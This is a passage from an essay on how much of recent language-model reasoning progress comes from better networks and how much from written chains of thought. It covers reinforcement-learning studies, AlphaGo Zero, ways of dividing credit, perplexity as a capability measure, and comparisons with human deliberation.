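
Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely changes the network. A linear approximation around the base model closely predicted a trained model's output probabilities, but it failed badly for models that had learned by imitating written solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning changes a model's output probabilities but not how the network represents errors in arithmetic. Small changes inside the network can still have large effects on a long solution, because every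 token affects the ones after it.

### Drawing more from a base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this by raising the probability of each complete solution to a power and rescaling. With a power of 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

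This differs from favouring the most likely token at each step. Suppose one opening word leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. The second word is more likely overall, at 0.6 to 0.4, and squaring the two words' probabilities increases its advantage. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions instead gives 0.16 for the first word and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, which makes the first more likely. The method therefore gives more weight to a word that leads to one highly likely solution than to a word that leads to several less likely ones.

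No computer can list every possible solution, so the algorithm starts from a draft, picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, depending mainly on the probability the model assigns to each. It repeats this many times without checking any answers. Karan and Du's method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and beat it on a programming test outside the training subject. The method is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) gets comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

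Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got a different result on harder problems. They applied Karan and Du's method to three base models and recovered only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. On AIME problems, the method gave no consistent gain, partly because the sampler more often repeated itself or never reached an answer when solutions were long.

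Zhang and colleagues then ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, the trained model's choice went into the text. This happened at about 4% of positions. They compared it with simpler changes on 120 AIME problems:

| How the solution was written | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
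| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

When the base model took 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered about 90% of the gain from training, and its solutions became nearly twice as long. The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once it had the right approach, but it was much worse at choosing the approach. Neither more confident choices nor extra pauses made up for that. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, so the trained model's advantage isn't simply a habit of stopping to check.

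With 256 attempts, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be chance, but the lead over the trained model is less likely to be. This suggests that reinforcement learning teaches useful decisions, which don't have to reduce variety.

### New skills from old parts

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Lifan Yuan and co-authors argued this in 2025 in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, where a model learned through reinforcement learning to apply one function to the result of another.

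*Composition-RL* (2026) did something similar with maths by joining two problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. Training on these pairs also helped with chains of three problems. On these chains, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

But models don't reliably combine skills that they practised separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual maths skills and much weaker ones on problems that combined them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle in which the model must reach a target using given numbers. The trained models could use more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions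 with unfamiliar structures, but they kept failing on some structures that were no deeper than others they had mastered.

All these experiments started from models whose pretraining data may have included similar combinations. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this by pretraining a 12-layer transformer on an artificial language. Its rules replace groups of letters with single letters, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The pretraining examples applied only one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to reduce most of the harder strings one rule at a time.

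The network learned to combine rules. It could turn "bae" directly into "a", skipping the intermediate "bc", and it reused such shortcuts on new strings. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts.

The experiment also worked in a real language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one step at a time, then used reinforcement learning on circuits too long to simplify that way. They tested it on four levels of these longer circuits, with 40 problems per level, and it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. It also learned a shortcut that the training had never required.

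This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure the base model almost never produces, though it builds it from parts the base model already had. It also connects the two meanings of "latent", because a shortcut does in one written step what used to take several, so training moved some of the computation out of the text and into the network.

Pretraining still determined what was possible. Shortcuts appeared only when the pretraining data contained long runs of reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps didn't help. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also controlled every stage of training and found that a model needs some exposure to a rare context in pretraining before reinforcement learning can extend its skills there. Adding a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning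 improved results on hard unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% with the same total computation.

### How written solutions change the weights

In Gwern's account of progress, each model learns from the previous model's reasoning. This requires a way to turn text into changes in a network's parameters, or weights. The simplest way is to let a model attempt problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the model to predict them token by token.

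Abdulsalam and colleagues compared copying successful solutions with reinforcement learning. Copying worked faster at first but then stopped improving, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones. Copying the successes reinforces the shortcut, while reinforcement learning also penalizes the failed attempts, so the shortcut becomes less common.

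In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's solutions instead of its own. The distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison learned this way to solve problems that its base model could not. This shows that written solutions can transfer ability from one network to another, but it doesn't explain how the stronger model acquired that ability.

Developers can also put model-written solutions into the training data of the next base model. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work that added reasoning data before the final stages of training and reported substantial gains, especially in maths. If a new base model is trained on solutions that an older model found through reinforcement learning, some of the new model's ability comes from the older model's reinforcement learning. Researchers who used pass@k to compare the new base model with its own reinforcement-trained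 version would attribute all of that ability to the base model.

To move the work inside the network as well, training has to either shorten the text or reward shorter routes to the answer. Deng and colleagues shortened the text by gradually removing the written steps, and Abdulsalam and colleagues rewarded shorter routes by using a token limit.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero allows a more exact version of Gwern's comparison with Go. David Silver and co-authors at DeepMind described this successor to AlphaGo in 2017. In one pass, its network estimated how good each move in a position was and who would win. A search program used these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations before each move of a training game, and usually found better moves than the network alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger.

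After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone, without search, had 3,055. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015. But search still added more than 2,000 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is only a rough guide when ratings are so far apart.

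If language models develop as AlphaGo Zero did, each generation will do more without writing out its reasoning, and writing it out will still add a great deal. The parallel is imperfect, because AlphaGo Zero's network learned which move the search had chosen and never had to reproduce the search, while a language model usually learns to write out all of its working.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so reinforcement learning created all of its skill. This worked because it played against itself and one side won every game, which gave even a very weak player something to learn from. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so it needs pretraining before there are enough successes to reinforce.

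### What "scaling alone" can mean

Larger-scale pretraining can make a solution frequent enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 0.08% of the time. If more pretraining raises the success rate to 2%, about 15% of groups contain one, so reinforcement learning has a success to reinforce nearly 200 times as often. The claim that scaling alone unlocks reasoning is most plausible as a claim about which solutions a model can produce at all.

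The claim that the base model already has the ability is much weaker as a claim about useful performance. A 2% success rate is of little use to someone who can't tell which of 100 answers are right, and no program can check the answers to most questions. Reinforcement learning makes the model reliable enough to use, and at least in controlled experiments it also builds procedures from parts that pretraining supplied. Even what pretraining supplies doesn't depend purely on scale, since the arrangement of the pretraining data determined whether Abdulsalam and colleagues' network could learn shortcuts at all.

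The public evidence comes mostly from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from fairly short training runs. Frontier companies use far more reinforcement learning and rarely release the base models behind their products, so outsiders can't measure how many problems those base models would solve given a thousand attempts at each.

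## Dividing recent progress between the network and the written reasoning

Suppose an old model and a new one take the same test, first without written steps and then with them. These scores are invented:

| | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 45% | 80% |

The score rises by 60 points, from 20 for the old model answering at once to 80 for the new model reasoning in writing. If we change the network first, the score goes from 20 to 45, so the network contributes 25 points and writing contributes the other 35. If we add writing first, the score goes from 20 to 30, so writing contributes 10 points and the new network contributes the other 50. The network's share of the gain could therefore be 42% or 83%, depending on which change we make first.

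The answers differ because writing adds only 10 points to the old model's score but 35 to the new one's. The extra 25 points require both a better network and written steps, so assigning them to either one is a convention. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made credits the network with 37.5 points and writing with 22.5. Economists use the same kind of average, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among partners. The average treats both changes equally, but neither change on its own would raise any of these scores by its average share.

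The starting point also matters. People were already getting models to reason in writing in 2022, so someone might start from the old model's 30% with written reasoning. Because both models then write, the better network seems to explain the whole 50-point gain, even if the new model writes thirty times as much.

With real models, one of the four scores is often missing. On Greenblatt's maths problems, GPT-4 got 17% without written steps, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% without them and 91% with them. If we count the change in network first, it accounts for 28 points of the 74-point gain. To count the written steps first, we would also need GPT-4's score with them.

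### Ord's case for longer chains

Ord's estimate that longer chains produced 82% of one model's gain on hard MATH problems also depends on the order in which the two contributions are measured. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different chain lengths and measured how far the base model fell below it. He credited this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer chains. On graduate-level science questions, he credited 9 points to reinforcement learning and 15 to longer chains, and on the mock maths competition, 4 and 45. A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but when Ord used curves that flatten out, reinforcement learning still contributed much less than longer chains.

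This method changes the network first, so any gain in score that needs both changes is credited to the writing. Changing the writing first would require the base model's score with chains 30 times as long. If such long chains would have helped the base model little before reinforcement learning, that order would credit nearly all of the gain to training.

Ord's order suits his main concern, the recurring cost of long chains, but his figures are less informative about how much the network changed. Both models also write out some reasoning at every length he compared, so even the 6 points he credits to training on the MATH problems don't measure unwritten reasoning.

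In October 2025 Ord also estimated what more reinforcement learning would add, using two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME problems from OpenAI's announcement of the model. Increasing the computation per answer a hundredfold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's training curve for o3 fits this estimate, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

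Developers could afford such increases because they initially spent so little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord cites a chart from xAI suggesting that the company had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. He expected developers would soon have to rely on longer chains for further gains.

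In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that it doesn't particularly seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and there are few data points. The choice of algorithm can also more than double the rate at which scores rise with reinforcement learning, at least in much smaller training runs.

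The reply also points out that the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost fell only by a factor of about three, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that costs overall fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, though benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models that account for some of the fall.

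So the models with the highest scores can write longer and longer chains of reasoning even as the amount of writing needed for a fixed score shrinks. Part of that saving comes from better networks replacing text, but part is just conciseness. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and a model that leaves out repetition doesn't necessarily do more work inside the network.

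### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining compute

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing methods of training, because going from 85% to 95% may be much harder than going from 45% to 55%. Ho and Berg used a different unit in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They asked how much more pretraining a model without reasoning training would have needed to match one with it:

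1. They collected the benchmark scores and estimated training computation of several models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the computation.
3. They took a reasoning model's score and used the curve to find the amount of pretraining that would produce it.
4. They divided that amount by the computation used to train the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

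On graduate-level science questions, o1 at its high setting was about nine times ahead of GPT-4o. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, centered around 10. Ho and Berg think reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the training computation, so the developer needed unusually little extra computation for an improvement of this size. Part of the improvement relied on longer answers, which take more computation each time someone uses the model.

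Ho and Berg also use this unit when they split Claude's gains evenly between training and thinking, so each contributes an equal factor of improvement rather than an equal number of percentage points. For example, if the total gain is a factor of nine, training and thinking each contribute a factor of three. The same gains could split very unevenly in Ord's percentage points.

Even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Sonnet 3.5, and turning thinking on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. On a logarithmic scale, roughly a quarter of the increase in length therefore came from the move from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off, the step that Ho and Berg credited to training.

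Ord provides a rough check, citing estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in computation per answer is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training computation. At that rate, chains 30 times as long are worth about ten times the training computation, which is the entire gain that Ho and Berg estimated. Training would then have contributed little beyond the ability to use long chains. I don't put much weight on this match, because one of the estimates Ord cites comes from programs that play the board game Hex, and Ho and Berg's range is very wide.

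### Where written steps help

The share also depends on the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues pooled results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Written steps helped a great deal in maths and logic but much less elsewhere. On the exam questions in MMLU, they made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

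Those models came from before the spread of reasoning training, and the benefits now extend to more tasks. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of them. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than five points higher. These gains include the effect of the training as well as the writing, so they aren't directly comparable with Sprague and colleagues' results, which came from the same model answering with and without written steps.

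Reasoning models showed little advantage at guessing where someone took a photograph or at writing fiction. Epoch AI suggests that developers find it harder to train for tasks whose answers a program can't easily check. But reasoning models did better on one benchmark that involves images. Several of them also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended creative answers, although GPT-4.5 probably had more training computation. Benchmarks favour questions with clear answers, where reasoning models do best, so the 10% figure probably understates how often written reasoning fails to help in ordinary use.

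### Two horizon trends

Time horizons seem to offer a more direct comparison. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days without written reasoning with METR's earlier estimate of 182 days for models that can reason in writing. Over three years, time horizons would grow nearly 8-fold at the first rate (about 2.9 doublings) and about 65-fold at the second (about 6 doublings). Ward and colleagues say the trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

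That may well be true, but the two growth rates don't establish it. If both had come from the same tasks, we could divide the 65-fold growth into 8-fold growth without writing and another 8-fold from writing. The network's share would then be about half when measured in doublings, but someone who compared 8 with 65 directly could say it was only about an eighth.

The tasks are very different. METR's are mostly software projects in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again, while Ward and colleagues' main suite is made up of questions with short answers. A model can improve at METR's tasks by using tools better or recovering from its mistakes, and little of that improvement would show in short answers. Even a model with no chain of thought would produce a lot of text in a software project, since it would still have to write the program.

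The statistical uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for the doubling time without written reasoning includes 182 days, so the true rates could be almost the same.

More recent figures make the gap look wider, but they cover a shorter period. METR revised its estimates in early 2026, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the horizon with written reasoning is now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 110 days. The 373-day figure averages over everything since GPT-2, so a fair comparison would use the same years for both.

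The longest horizons are also hard to measure. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so the revision added longer ones. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of METR's tasks (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). The trend for unwritten reasoning has changed too, since Ward and colleagues fitted it before the release of GPT-6 Astra, whose maths horizon was almost nine times its predecessor's.

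Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The index's estimated turning point came five months before OpenAI released o1, though such dates are imprecise.

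The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in pace. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have reached Anthropic later. This would strengthen the case that reasoning training drives progress, since progress would have sped up after it at two companies. It still wouldn't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the long chains of written reasoning that came with it.

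### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity might seem to isolate the network's contribution, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning and without any written reasoning. OpenAI also says a chain of thought doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, overfeed.news reports. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

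OpenAI published figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI says that a model with a log-perplexity of around 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The steep fall may partly be a delayed improvement, so it doesn't necessarily mean that pretraining research has become seven times as productive. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months.

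The flat stretch before it may also be misleading. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens hold 10% more text on average, a model that predicts the text as well as before would have a 10% higher log-perplexity per token, so 0.90 would become 0.99. This could hide progress in pretraining and make reasoning training look responsible for too much of the improvement.

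In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument, which use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

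| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below both o1 and o3. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that perplexity tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Better prediction made GPT-4.5 stronger than GPT-4o, but perplexity doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning and written reasoning would add.

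Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But o3 also writes long chains of thought, so its 22-point lead comes from the training and the writing together. These figures also don't include a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reasoning training. Such a model would score 159 if the two improvements simply added up, and higher if better networks gain more from written reasoning, as in the invented example.

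Ord's estimate assumes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 started from much the same base as its predecessors, and Kaplan's figures are consistent with this. Sonnet 3.5, its October 2024 update and Sonnet 3.7 have nearly identical perplexity, although their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Ho and Berg had to make the same assumption.

Perplexity thus tracks ability best among models with similar post-training. It was a poor guide to OpenAI's progress between GPT-4o and o3, but it may be a better guide to progress in 2026, when pretraining began improving quickly again. It measures prediction averaged over all kinds of text, so two models with the same perplexity could still differ greatly in how many steps of reasoning they can complete without writing them down.

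### Data for a fair division

To divide the gains fairly, researchers would need to run the same models on the same tasks at every reasoning budget, starting from zero. The opening example might then look like this, again with invented scores:

| Reasoning tokens | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| 300 | 27% | 54% | 27 |
| 3,000 | 30% | 68% | 38 |
| 30,000 | 30% | 80% | 50 |

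Such a table is more useful than a single share. The old model stops improving after 3,000 tokens, so writing more would not let it match even the new model's immediate answers. The new model keeps improving with longer chains, and its lead over the old one doubles between the first row and the last.

The first row would need the same precautions as any no-CoT test. In the other rows, researchers should record how many tokens each model used, since a model may stop well short of its limit. They would also need to prepare the models for short budgets, since reasoning models tend to write at length.

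Developers could go further by testing each model before and after reinforcement learning. Ord particularly wants to see what happens when a developer increases reinforcement learning tenfold and changes nothing else. Outsiders can't learn this by comparing released models, because each new release includes other improvements. Separating the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and written reasoning would mean averaging over six possible orders instead of two.

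A study of pretraining shows how researchers could do this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested whether better data or better model designs contributed more from 2019 to 2025. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year and trained models on combinations of the two, including combinations that nobody had used at the time. Better data improved computing efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Their largest training runs used about a millionth of the computation that Ord gives for pretraining a frontier model, so the ratio may not hold at full scale.

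The equivalent experiment for reasoning would be to train an old base model and a new one with the same modern reinforcement learning, then test both at every reasoning budget. This would show how well the old network could have used long chains of thought if its developers had known how to train it to do so. OpenAI could start with the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, if it still has them.

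## Comparison with human thinking

Researchers often describe the two kinds of reasoning in terms from psychology. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), an early example, treats a chain of thought as "System 2", or slow, deliberate thought, and an immediate answer as "System 1", or intuition.

In the full analogy, a forward pass corresponds to a quick judgement, a written chain of reasoning to deliberate thought, and training to the practice that turns deliberate thought into quick judgement. If models divided their work as people do, problems that take people longer should lead to longer chains, and writing out reasoning should hurt models' performance on the tasks where deliberation hurts people's. Training should move work from the text into the network. A model should also be able to answer immediately roughly those questions that people can answer at a glance, and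 need to write for the rest.

### Fast and slow thinking

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, and need some reflection to see that it costs 5. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT often wrote out steps when solving puzzles of this kind, but still solved most of them when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer. They credited it with "well-developed intuition". But these puzzles are designed to mislead human intuition, so ChatGPT's quick, correct answers differ from most people's first responses. The model may also have seen similar puzzles in training.

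The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich set out a careful version of this two-part theory in 2013. They defined intuition as thinking that runs by itself, without needing working memory, the small store in which people hold things in mind. They treated speed as only a typical feature of it. Deliberate thought does need working memory, and it lets people consider imaginary situations without confusing them with the real one. A written chain fits this description of deliberate thought fairly well, because the text holds intermediate results for later use. A forward pass runs by itself, as intuition does, but the model also produces every word of its written reasoning through forward passes, so it has a single mechanism that it can use once or many times.

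David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018 that such theories group together features that often occur separately, such as being fast, unintentional and unconscious. Someone typing a letter, for example, types quickly and with little attention, but on purpose. These features can occur separately in models too. GPT-5.5 got every problem in one arithmetic benchmark right without written reasoning, so its quick answers can be as exact as a careful calculation. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* raises a related doubt, arguing that reflection improves people's choices without switching them to a different process.

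If written reasoning works like System 2, more of it should make a model less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this prediction by varying how long models could reason, and its results count against the analogy. Readers may still trust a long chain of reasoning. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) found that people consider deliberate thinkers smarter and more trustworthy than intuitive ones, even after accounting for accuracy. ChatGPT showed the same preference.

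### How practice changes a skill

Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that practice replaces a procedure with memory. Someone who has to say which letter comes three after F will at first count "G, H, I". Each attempt leaves a memory of the answer, and eventually one of these memories comes to mind before the counting finishes. The time needed, T, falls with the number of attempts, N, roughly as

T = a + b × N^(−c)

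where a is the time that no amount of practice removes. If c is 0.5, four times as much practice halves the rest. On this account, practice with F doesn't help much with a letter the person hasn't practised.

Wang and colleagues' small network developed in the opposite direction. It memorised its two-hop facts first, and only much later learned a procedure that worked on new ones. If a language model starts giving immediate answers after being trained on written solutions, it might have memorised the answers or learned a procedure, so testers need new problems to tell which.

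William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that experts also see a problem differently. They let chess players look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found a small advantage for masters. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which can suggest good moves.

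Mental abacus is a closer human parallel to Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing written steps. Its users learn to calculate with real beads, then with imagined ones. Most people acquire the skill only after using a real abacus has become automatic, according to *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains*. It also describes a 38-person study by Frank and Barner, who proposed that visual working memory stores the imagined abacus column by column.

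Abacus experts' mental calculations seem to depend little on words. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes experts who could add ten numbers of three to five digits while answering simple questions about other subjects, without slowing down or making more mistakes. But they found extra mathematical questions very difficult. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a skilled user who lost her mental abacus after a stroke. As it returned, her brain activity during calculation shifted from language areas to visual and spatial ones.

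Someone using a mental abacus moves imagined beads in sequence, updating the same mental picture each time, rather than making a quick judgement. Looped transformers and continuous latent reasoning are better comparisons than a standard forward pass, which can't keep returning to the same layers to make such updates.

People also learn while they work. Someone who solves ten similar problems will usually be faster on the eleventh. A released model can use earlier solutions that are still in its prompt, but its parameters stay the same until a developer trains it again.

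### Grandmaster chess without search

A network can learn to choose chess moves without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in total. To choose a move, their program ran the network once for each legal move and picked the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without exploring any replies.

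The model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorised positions can't explain its strength.

The player's rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The player could also consult Stockfish when its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, to avoid switching aimlessly between winning plans.

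Search still helps a strong network. In the same study, the network that chooses moves in another program, Leela Chess Zero, had a tournament rating of 2,292 on its own, while the full program reached 2,858 with 400 simulations per move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer 15-layer Leela network, which chooses each move in a single pass, beat a player rated above 2,100 by five games to none, though that opponent was far below grandmaster level.

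General language models that reason in writing have so far played chess much worse than the best chess networks. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known case of one reaching competition level through reasoning in words. The gap between the "intuitive" chess networks and the "deliberate" language models has more to do with training than with the two kinds of thinking. The chess network learned from the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's analysis and can only play chess.

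### Whether thought needs words

Human reasoning seems to depend surprisingly little on language, although a model's chain of thought reads like someone talking to themselves. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence from people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage. Some can still solve maths problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. In healthy people, the brain's language areas are largely inactive during maths, formal logic and reading computer code, while other areas become active.

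Language may matter more while children are learning to think, but Fedorenko and colleagues consider the evidence for this mixed. Some deaf children spend years with little access to any language and still learn mathematics and complex reasoning, though some of these abilities develop late. Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* rejects their broader conclusion and argues that language creates thoughts.

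People also differ in how much they experience an inner voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech with 46 who reported little. Both groups saw lists of five words and typed them from memory. On lists of dissimilar words, the first group put an average of 4.2 words in the right place and the second 3.7. The second group also had more difficulty judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, but was no worse at switching between addition and subtraction.

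Nedergaard suggests in an article from the University of Copenhagen (2024) that people with little inner speech may have learned other strategies. Some said they tapped a different finger for each of two kinds of task. The study relied on people's reports of their own experience, and *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* disputes its conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all.

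A standard transformer can't reason at length without writing, so its text works more like notes on paper than like an inner voice. People also use paper for long multiplication, mainly because they can't hold all the digits in mind.

### Solving time and chain length

If chains of thought work like human deliberation, they should be longest on the problems that take people longest. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in 2025 on seven types of problem, timing people's answers and counting the tokens in reasoning models' chains. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that simple arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

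*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains and the time people took averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 across types. The 0.57 means that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only seven averages and the types of problem differ greatly in difficulty.

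Critics replied in the journal that had published the study. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it wrote at length even about 2 + 2. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, comparing the two systems to a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues answered that their finding concerns how much work problems take to solve, which can be similar even when the mechanisms differ.

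Hu and Wang ran two open models at low, medium and high effort and found almost the same correlations with human times at each level. This is a weak test, because the setting hardly changed the length of the chains. Their arithmetic results are more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version of a problem, such as adding three numbers instead of two. Hu and Wang also cite earlier work in which copying a reasoning model's chains evidently didn't teach other models to spend effort in the same places. Those models' correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original.

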